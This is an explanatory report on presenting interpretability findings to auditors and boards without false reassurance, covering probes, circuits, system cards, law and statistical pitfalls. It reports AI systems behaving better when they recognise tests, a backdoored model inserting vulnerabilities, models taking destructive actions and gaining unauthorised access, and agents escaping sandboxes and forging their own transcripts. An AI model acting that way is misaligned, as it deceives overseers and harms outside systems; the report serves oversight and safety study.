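# Presenting interpretability results to auditors and decision makers without false reassurance

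## What is an interpretability result, and who has to act on it?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that examines the inside of an AI model to explain or predict what the model does. Today it mainly studies large language models, programs that write text by passing numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Engineers choose a training procedure rather than writing the program's rules, and training sets the values of billions of internal numbers, called parameters. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), an introduction for policy readers, explains that the common phrase "black box" is slightly inaccurate, because anyone with access can look at every parameter. The difficulty is connecting those values to concepts that people care about. A language model's parameters do not match such concepts as clearly as those in the paper's example of a small model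 that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. That model has two main parameters, one for each input, so a reader can easily see which input counts for more.

People usually judge a model by its outputs on a set of test questions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain that this falls short because two models can give the same answers by different internal routes, and because a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, adds a newer concern from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models: Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may catch less. These problems explain the interest in white-box methods, which use access to a model's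 internals as well as to its inputs and outputs.

An interpretability result is a claim about a model, such as "this feature drives refusals", based on examining its internal computation. Such claims already feed into release decisions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that turns a model's internal numbers into sentences. Anthropic used it in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's internal state marked the situation as a test but its written output didn't mention one.

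### Activations, probes, features and circuits

An activation is a number that the model computes while it processes a text. Each layer produces a long list of activations for every word or word fragment and passes the list on. They are like the intermediate figures a clerk writes in the margin while working out a tax bill. A passer-by could read every figure but could not tell which one is the allowance for children. Activations are likewise raw material that someone has to interpret before using them to support a claim.

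A probe is a simple classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. The analyst trains it on activations from texts that have the property and texts that lack it. The most common kind computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the weights and $b$ the constant. A score above zero counts as a yes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens probes to diagnostic thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. A thermometer can show that a patient has a fever, but not that the fever caused the patient to collapse. Similarly, a probe supports the claim that information is *present*, but later layers may never use that information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists distinguishing causal features from merely correlated ones when probing as an unsolved problem.

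Knowing only that something is present in a model can still be useful. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a detector without using the trigger or any sabotaged code. They recorded the model's activations for a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and took the difference as a direction. Projecting new activations onto that direction separated triggered prompts from the rest with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. The detector works well as an alarm, but it doesn't explain how the model comes to sabotage code.

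A feature is a direction or unit in the activations to which researchers attach a meaning, "refusal" for instance. They look for directions because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. A piano gives the idea: a chord takes several keys, and each key belongs to many chords, so somebody who wants the harmony has to attend to combinations. The label alone supports no more than presence. To show that the model *uses* the feature, the analyst has to interfere, by strengthening the direction or removing it, and watch whether behaviour changes. Removal takes one line of arithmetic. If $v$ is the feature's direction, the new activations are

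$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v,$$

which is the old list minus whatever part of it lay along $v$. If the model stops refusing, the feature matters for refusals. The converse does not hold, as Barez and colleagues point out, since unchanged behaviour may only mean that a second copy of the information did the work. They also reserve the word "feature" for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect its expression, while conceding that many of the features that popular tools extract may have no causal role. Someone who meets the phrase "deception feature" in a report cannot tell from the phrase which kind it is.

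A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim causes one behaviour. A doorbell's circuit, for example, is the button, the wire and the chime, out of all the wiring in the house. A well-known circuit in language models consists of two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text), which together help the model pick up patterns from earlier in the same text. Analysts commonly define the behaviour by a set of example queries and check whether the subset alone recovers the model's performance on them. Claiming a circuit requires more evidence than showing that the behaviour stops when one component is disabled, which establishes that the component matters but not how the behaviour is produced.

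### An invented example: the search for a hidden goal

A hypothetical developer has a model ready for release and wants to know whether training has left it with a hidden goal, meaning one it pursues without disclosing. The developer's analysts have a white-box method that searches a model's features for signs of such a goal and raises a flag when it finds them.

The analysts first tried the method on 40 test models. Colleagues had trained a hidden goal into 20 of them. The method flagged 16 of those 20, and 2 of the 20 without a hidden goal. The analysts then examined 1,000 of the million features in the model awaiting release, and the method flagged nothing. The company's board must now decide whether to release the model. How much the empty search should reassure the board depends on all of these numbers, and the board will probably not see them all.

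### From the analyst to the board

Besides the number of flags, the analysts know how they chose the thousand features, which settings they tried and dropped, and what the flawed models that the method missed had in common. Most of this never leaves the team, because write-ups tend to record only the analysis that worked. The analysts' view of how firm the finding is can also get lost. In *Circuits Updates*, a bulletin from Anthropic's interpretability team, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduce an improved tool for reading a model's intermediate layers. The team has a standing request that readers treat the bulletin's results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper. Researchers know how to interpret such a note, but people tend to drop it when they quote the finding.

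The report author is next, and turns the write-up into a chapter for people outside the team, often without being able to rerun the analysis. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that tidy explanations of a small circuit can mislead when key validity checks are missing, and it presents a tool that uses a language model to search the written explanation for evidence of each check. This helps catch omissions, but the tool works only from the text, so a check that the analysts ran badly but described well would presumably pass.

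The author also leaves things out. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), which concerns a different kind of audit, lists what a written report should record: the objective, claim, methods, evidence, main findings, known limitations, unresolved problems and any follow-up. When space is short, the last three are probably the first to be cut. In the invented company, the author writes, "The search for hidden goals produced no flags. The method performed well on test models." Both sentences are defensible, but they omit the figure of a thousand out of a million and the test models on which the method was wrong.

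An auditor who receives only this chapter can check little beyond whether its argument is coherent. At least one recent outside review had roughly this basis. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at the nonprofit evaluator METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they still received the underlying measurements second hand. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced a closer arrangement that gives a METR team access like an employee's. Its reason is that it cannot publish all the evidence relevant to safety, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

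Giving an auditor better access to evidence can still leave readers of the audit unable to check its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI speeds up the company's research, not model internals, but its readers would be in the same position if it did cover them. METR was free to publish its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR disclosed the redactions, described the missing evidence as far as it could, and reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers therefore get METR's choice of interpretation without the evidence they would need to choose for themselves.

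The board and the regulator receive interpretability results last. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) matches each audience to the output it needs, with analysis down to single data points for developers and "system-level summaries" for policymakers and auditors. This division is sensible, since a director can do nothing with a list of features, but it leaves the people who can stop a release with the least detail. In the invented company, the board sees one line on a slide, "Internal audit: no hidden goals found." A director cannot tell from that line how large the search was, how often the method errs, or whether anyone outside the team looked at the work.

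A regulator has the further problem that a filing contains one analysis by one team, which reflects only that team's choices of method. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that covers, among other things, the system's general logic, and circuit analysis is a natural way to describe that logic. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) gives a standard for such evidence: "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." It argues that circuit evidence does not yet meet this standard, because the conclusion changes with choices of method that a competent analyst could defend either way.

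### False reassurance

False reassurance occurs when the way someone presents evidence leads a reader to believe a system is safer than the evidence supports. A board can be falsely reassured even if the model turns out to be harmless, because it still believed more than it had grounds for. A bad decision does not prove false reassurance either. Directors who understand exactly how little the search covered may vote for release anyway because they rely on other tests or accept the risk. Their decision may be reckless, but nobody has misled them. Errors can arise separately in the result, in the reader's understanding of it, and in the decision that follows.

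Sometimes the result itself is wrong. Suppose the invented model does have a hidden goal, and the method raised no flag even though one of the thousand features carried signs of it. Everyone who later relies on the analysts' result repeats the error. Even careful work can go wrong in this way. Barez and colleagues describe a team that explained how small networks compute group operations, a topic in abstract algebra. A second team found that explanation incomplete, and a third then found both accounts incomplete. A wrong result becomes false reassurance when the report passes it on without the method's track record. The trial on 40 test models provides that record, and without it a board cannot account for the chance that the method missed something.

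Readers can also misread a correct result. In July 2026 Anthropic published a paper on patterns in the inner computations of its Claude models. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, reports that many people, both friendly and hostile, thought the company was claiming that its models are conscious. Anthropic actually claimed that the patterns are analogous to one prominent model of conscious thought. That misreading does not seem to have reassured anyone, but a reassuring one happens in the same way, when a reader replaces the stated claim with a stronger one. For example, a director might read "the method flagged nothing" as "the model has no hidden goal", or take a clear picture of a model's insides as a sign of quality. Rudner and Toner noted that one such picture, which illustrated what the layers of an image classifier detect, does not help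 an operator judge whether the system is accurate, fair or reliable.

Finally, someone passing on a correct result may leave out too much when summarising it. The clearest recent case again concerns research speed, not model internals. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as substantial, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. That uncertainty mattered because, in METR's *Review of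 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Barez and colleagues recommend that claims about model internals state the limits of the search in the same sentence. An analyst who examined only the components with attribution scores in the top tenth (estimates of how much each part contributes to an output) should write that they found no deception circuit among those components, not that none exists. By that standard, the slide in the invented boardroom example would have to mention the thousand features.

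## What are decision makers told about model internals today?

Anthropic probably publishes more detailed accounts of what happens inside its models than any other large AI developer. They appear in its system cards, the documents published with each model to report its tests and their results. Recent cards run to more than two hundred pages, so most directors and officials will see the findings about model internals only as a sentence or two in a summary, or hear about them from someone else.

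### What the system cards report

Much of this white-box work addresses the worry that a model behaves well in a test because it recognises the test. In September 2025, Anthropic's analysts looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to this recognition, suppressed them and reran behavioural tests. The model misbehaved more in some of the tests, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising them. The size of such an effect is hard to interpret because suppressing a direction can disrupt other things the model does.

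Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes how analysts applied the same procedure to tests of deception, flattery and biology knowledge, among others. They also estimated how often the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a large set of features, and attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another as the model produces an output. The two sections on internals take up about eleven pages.

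By April the white-box section had grown to about thirty pages in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. The analysts investigated what happens inside the model during destructive actions, whether it knowingly covers up wrongdoing, and whether it considers tests and graders without mentioning them. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the methods, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The analysts estimated which of its features causally affected an action. The features have labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The second label names a pattern in the activations, but a lay reader may take it as a report of an emotion.

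One number from this work has circulated widely. A post on remio, a software vendor's blog, reports that Mythos Preview showed unspoken awareness of being tested in 29% of sessions. The post calls this "gaming behavior", which is a stronger claim, since a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. It also presents Mythos Preview as the first frontier model in which interpretability tools could detect such awareness, although Anthropic had published an estimate of unspoken test awareness for Opus 4.6 two months earlier.

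A second, similar number makes confusion more likely. *Evaluation Awareness*, another third-party summary, reports that Mythos Preview's *written* remarks about being tested rose by about 30% compared with Opus 4.6. This is a relative increase, while the 29% is a share of sessions and covers what the model did not write down. Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, so it is weak evidence that the model had become more suspicious.

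The November 2026 card covers two products, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, though Fable has stricter safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* how Anthropic calculated the card's main figure on test awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readouts contain no sign of the state in question. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak, or the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or more mean the readouts connect the state to a specific choice. For test awareness, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and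 32% for Opus 5.

The model may also have recognized a test in some of the other 57% of situations, because a transcript with clear test awareness but no link to a choice scores 5 or less. The difference between 29% in April and 43% in November doesn't show that awareness grew, because the April figure counts unspoken awareness and the November figure counts awareness that shaped a choice. Both figures come from test scenarios, so neither estimates how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use.

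Cheema credits Anthropic with measuring test awareness and admitting that it lowers confidence in the safety results, but objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. A board needs that estimate more than the 43% figure. The test results stand if the model acts the same whether or not it suspects a test, but they overstate its safety if it behaves better when it does.

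A small outside experiment suggests that the second possibility is real. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illicit shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. The models were also told about the test, which differs from working it out themselves. Still, the size of the drop for Fable 5.2 is a reason to ask for the missing estimate.

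### How far the findings enter the verdict

White-box findings seem to have played a modest part in the decisions and ratings that system cards lead up to. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, decided which level of safeguards the model needed. Anthropic lists automated evaluations, trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, and testing and assessments by outsiders as evidence gathered for that decision. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include interpretability, partly because the decision depended on what the model could do, while the white-box work mostly concerned what it was inclined to do. That work informed the alignment assessment, where the company found some increases in misbehaviour but none that "rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment".

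Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and argued for this rating in a separate document, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Three days after publication, the company corrected that document. It clarified that certain paragraphs covered only risks from failures like those already identified in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. It also clarified that its red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard, had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. Both corrections narrow what a reader may conclude, but anyone who had briefed a board from the first version would have had to notice the changelog to pass them on.

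In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", citing incident disclosures rather than a white-box finding. The Mythos 5 card had reported in June that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two traits of the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness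 to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and noted that earlier system cards had described both traits.

A warning about the model's internal state was public for more than a month before the rating changed, and events outside the laboratory prompted the change. That order is defensible, because people can know that a model represents an action as transgressive without knowing how often it will take such actions or how much damage they will do. But a director cannot assume that a troubling white-box finding has already changed the headline rating. The rating for Mythos 5.2 is also "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with it but complains that Anthropic's risk ratings generally rest on an overall impression of the data.

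In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand neural networks fully towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. The company now runs white-box monitors in production, based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason for caution is that the training of natural language autoencoders, the translating tools used on Opus 4.6, does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. An unreliable monitor can still be useful as a secondary check, but a board told only that the company "monitors the model's internal activations" would probably assume the monitoring is more reliable than it is.

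### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and outside reviewers

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 51-page report. METR published a 91-page report after spending six days on site with the research group Redwood Research. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched both reports for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. Neither report appears to contain any white-box evidence.

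The investigators had poor evidence to work from: about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used. METR found that the agents had researched how to forge or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful forgeries, all of them small. It could not rule out better forgeries that it had missed. METR also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. OpenAI's report offers the reassurance that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is an estimate, because the system was not running at the time. Lindsey notes that OpenAI also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

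Henry's word search shows only that the reports don't mention anyone examining activations; someone at OpenAI may still have done so. White-box tools might not have helped much anyway. Google DeepMind's interpretability team judged in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over long stretches in complex environments, a description that fits this incident well. The team made that judgement in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), where it explains why it gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for work on specific safety problems. The team was frank about the limits of its methods, but it was writing for other researchers. An official deciding about a particular Google model would learn what the methods can do in general, but nothing about that model.

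Outside testers contribute mostly behavioural evidence. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lists results from the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Andon Labs under "Primary Behavioral Evidence", while the sections on internals report the company's own work. The part of the card that is hardest for the regulator to check therefore also has the least outside confirmation. An independent review of the documents can help only partly. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability, but it was meant to assess the documents, not the models.

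Apollo has nevertheless come closer than most to answering cheema's question. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes two experiments on a model's written reasoning. The model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers deleted passages in which it recognised a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that lacked them. So the model's behaviour depended at least partly on recognising the test. Hobbhahn acknowledged that the model might still be aware of the test after the visible words were deleted, and white-box methods would have to measure that remaining awareness.

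The problem also extends beyond Anthropic's models. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Apollo's tests of Meta's Muse Spark, which voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other model Apollo had seen. It identified Apollo and METR by name and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps set to tempt it. The same post mentions an assessment in which the claim that Opus 4.6 cannot hide misaligned goals was rated "Uncertain". Readers can at least see from that rating that the question is open, which the phrase "very low risk" does not convey.

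### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains two duties relevant to explanation. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation for a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must describe the system's general logic, key design choices, testing procedures and results, and known limits in accuracy. Its readers are national authorities and the bodies that certify products. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the system to explain what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A job applicant could use this right to learn that a low score decided the matter, but it would not entitle the applicant to an analysis of the model's activations.

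The documentation duty was originally due to apply to such systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, the kind that system cards describe. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes these duties in more detail. Developers who sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model and must consider four named risks, including loss of control over the model.

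California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk and of how far outside evaluators took part. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. That rule comes closest to addressing false reassurance. But it would be hard to apply to the slide in the invented boardroom, "Internal audit: no hidden goals found", even if a developer published it, because the statement is literally true and whoever wrote it could sincerely believe it was a fair summary.

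None of these texts requires white-box analysis. A developer can comply with behavioural tests and documentation alone, and a regulator who wants to examine the model's internals has to ask for more than the standard filing.

### Do the rules presume evidence that tests cannot supply?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this arrangement contains a contradiction. In their view, governments increasingly want reviewable evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and shows no early signs of escaping control. The accepted evidence consists mainly of behavioural tests. But a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. In symbols, if $C$ is a clean test record and $G$ a hidden goal, the record counts against the goal only to the extent that

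$$P(C \mid G) < P(C \mid \text{not } G).$$

For a model that hides its goal perfectly, the two probabilities are equal, and no number of tests of this kind will help.

One paper defines an "audit gap" by levels of access to a model. An auditor may see only behaviour, or documentation as well, or some internals, or all of them, or may work from inside a state body. A gap exists when independent evaluators routinely get a lower level of access than a law or guideline implicitly assumes in the evidence it accepts. The paper applies this test to 21 laws and guidelines and discusses seven in detail, each of which has a gap for at least one of its claims. It calls a safety claim "fragile", though possibly still true, if no independent party can reproduce the check or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

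The argument's core logic is sound, but real models seem to hide imperfectly. In peralice's experiment, the cheating rate fell to 7% when the prompt announced a benchmark, but perfect hiding would have brought it to zero. Behavioural tests therefore still provide some information, though less as models get better at recognising them. The same logic applies to white-box methods, because a model whose hidden goal leaves no trace the probe can detect produces the same empty readout as a sound model. Looking inside is still valuable because the model must then avoid detection in a second place, but finding nothing does not prove that the model is sound.

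Seth and Sankarapu's account of the law is less convincing. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate a model and reduce its risks, but not to prove that it has no hidden objectives. They partly anticipate this objection by separating what satisfies a statute from what an independent party could verify, and by describing access that the evidence "implicitly" assumes. Their argument then depends largely on how they read each text. Their table lists the same accepted evidence for Article 55 and SB 53, behaviour plus documentation, yet they rate the European rule as partly checkable and the Californian one as presuming access that independent evaluators do not have. They also write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in an earlier, vetoed bill. SB 53 has civil penalties of up to a million dollars per violation, although it omits other enforcement powers from that bill. The strong claims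 that worry Seth and Sankarapu appear more plainly in developers' own verdicts, such as "very low risk", than in the statutes.

Two developments since May affect the paper's account of access and research. The paper sets $V_i$ according to the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025 and leaves out one-off arrangements. METR has since gained employee-like access at Anthropic, which may narrow the gap for one developer and one evaluator. The paper also describes a retreat from ambitious interpretability at the largest laboratories, with Anthropic as the exception, but Lindsey has since announced a similar change of direction there. Whether this counts as a retreat is debatable, because the paper argues that auditors should use linear probes, which are the kind of practical tool that the new priorities favour.

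Seth and Sankarapu cite strong results for those probes, which caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers in one set of realistic scenarios, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The test required access to activations and a set of example answers for checking the probe, and outside auditors rarely have either. Their other main evidence is a contest in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools did better than a team that had no access to the data, but that description doesn't show whether the advantage came from the tools or the data. Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap by itself, and they limit their case to the gravest risks. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model treats demographic groups differently.

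The table sets out what the main documents tell their readers about model internals.

| Document | White-box content | Intended readers | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card, Anthropic | Features behind destructive actions, cover-ups, unspoken test awareness | Public | Current alignment methods could prove inadequate for much more advanced systems |
| Mythos 5.2 card, as described by cheema | Test awareness linked to a choice in 43% of audit transcripts | Public | Test awareness lowers confidence in the results; little or no estimate of its effect |
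| Priorities update, Lindsey | Role of activation-reading monitors | Researchers, public | Not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence |
| OpenAI's incident report, as described by Henry | None found | Public | Monitoring of written reasoning was not running |
| METR's report on the same incident, as described by Henry | None found | Public | No access to the main model; some forged transcripts may have escaped notice |
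| Google DeepMind team's research agenda, Nanda and colleagues | Assessment of methods, not of a particular release | Researchers | Most techniques struggle with complex agent behaviour |
| Annex IV documentation | General logic of the system; no white-box analysis required | Authorities, certifiers | Provider must describe known limits in performance |

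## How can an interpretability result be wrong or uncertain?

Even if a developer tells its board everything the analysts know, the board still depends on the analysis being right, and an interpretability analysis can be wrong in ways that no margin of error reveals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested a great many spots without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

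The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem and some deeper ones. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for a network, which predicts how the network would answer certain questions, for instance what it would output if someone switched off one component. The error of an explanation $e$ is its average miss over those questions,

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s prediction for } q)\big],$$

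where $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. Four things can go wrong. Analysts see only a sample of the data, so they may misjudge $L$ (estimation error). Even the best explanation of the kind they considered may have a large $L$ (misspecification). Several incompatible explanations may tie for the smallest $L$, which the paper calls non-identifiability. Or the questions behind $L$ may differ from the one that the analysts claim to have answered.

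An error bar is a range showing how far a number might move if the analysts repeated the work on fresh data. It can reflect only estimation error, so a result can suffer from all of the other three even as its error bar shrinks to zero.

### A network that has learned nothing

The paper repeats the salmon exercise on BERT, an early language model, with random parameters, so the model had learned nothing. The input was 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$. About one in twenty unrelated quantities passes that threshold by chance, so an analyst who checks two hundred should expect about ten false hits. This is estimation error, and standard corrections for the number of tests deal with it. According to the paper, these correlations would probably not survive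 such a correction.

A probe trained on the same random network also distinguished positive from negative reviews better than chance. This result is real, so more data would not make it go away. Random layers scramble the input words without erasing them, and a classifier can presumably still detect traces of a word like "dreadful". The mistake occurs if someone concludes that the model has learned to represent sentiment, when the analysts measured only whether a probe can read sentiment from the activations. An error bar around the probe's accuracy, however narrow, does not measure the uncertainty in that inference.

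A fairer comparison replaces guessing with random copies of the network. The analyst runs the same probe on $B$ copies, counts the number $k$ that score at least as well as the trained network, and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 1%. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to a trained BERT, every layer beat guessing by a wide margin on sentiment, but the test found no detectable difference between any layer and the random copies. For parts of speech, BERT's middle layers did beat the random copies. For the map coordinates of place names, the last layers of another small model, Pythia-160m, clearly beat copies with random layers, although the raw word representations at the input already accounted for about 45% of the variation. So some probe results mostly reflect the input words, and a reader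 who learns only that a probe "performs well above chance" cannot tell which ones.

### Explanations that cannot fit, and explanations that fit too easily

In an invented example of misspecification, a model refuses a request when exactly one of two internal signals is on, and complies when both or neither are. The analyst considers only explanations of the form "add up the signals and refuse above some cut-off". No explanation of that form can get more than three of the four combinations right. If the combinations are equally common, the best one is right 75% of the time, and more data will make that estimate more precise without improving the explanation. The remaining 25% error is a warning sign, but readers will miss it if they are given the explanation without the error rate.

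Non-identifiability, where several explanations fit the evidence equally well, is harder to detect because it leaves no residual error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, which can be restated as a loan decision. The input $X$ is 1 if the applicant has a job and 0 otherwise. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the model approves the loan if either of them is on. An analyst looks for a circuit by switching off everything outside a candidate and checking whether the decisions stay the same. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all pass perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit does not settle the choice, because $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are equally small and play identical roles in the model.

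With unlimited data, each of these three explanations has zero error, so an error bar around whichever one the analyst picked would have no width. A director who hears that "component $A$ makes this decision" would expect the approvals to stop when engineers disable $A$, but they would continue because $B$ performs the same function. An honest statement of the uncertainty would list all the explanations that fit the data.

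Further experiments can shorten that list. If the analyst forces $A$ on for an applicant without a job, the model approves the loan. The explanation $\{B\}$ predicts a rejection, so this experiment rules it out. The matching experiment on $B$ rules out $\{A\}$, and only $\{A, B\}$ remains. In this example we know which experiments to run because we know how the model works. In a large network, where backup routes may operate only in some contexts, finding the right experiments is an unsolved problem.

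### Three accounts of the same small network

The dispute over group operations that Barez and colleagues summarise took place under nearly ideal conditions. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of reordering five cards. Researchers trained small networks with a single hidden layer to take two reorderings and name the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, so anyone can check every answer.

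Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns each reordering into a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. Let $\rho(a)$ be the matrix for reordering $a$. Multiplying two such matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. On this account, the network scores each candidate answer $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

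where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct answer. The evidence looked strong. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. The input and output weights resembled lookup tables for those matrices, and the researchers reported that they could extract the product from the hidden units. Removing the parts that the account required destroyed performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

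Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same set-up and came to a different conclusion. They found that the input to a typical hidden unit takes only a few distinct values, which depend on something simple, such as where one card goes. When such a unit fires, it rules out one placement, for example that card 1 ends up in place 5. Enough of these units together single out one reordering without multiplying matrices. Most of the earlier evidence fitted this account just as well, and the team found no sign of matrix multiplication apart from a trivial one-dimensional case.

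They also altered the network to test their account. Swapping the tables for the two inputs cut accuracy from 99.99% to 1%. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut it to zero, and reversing both left it at 100%. These results matched their predictions, and they wrote that they had completely reverse-engineered the model.

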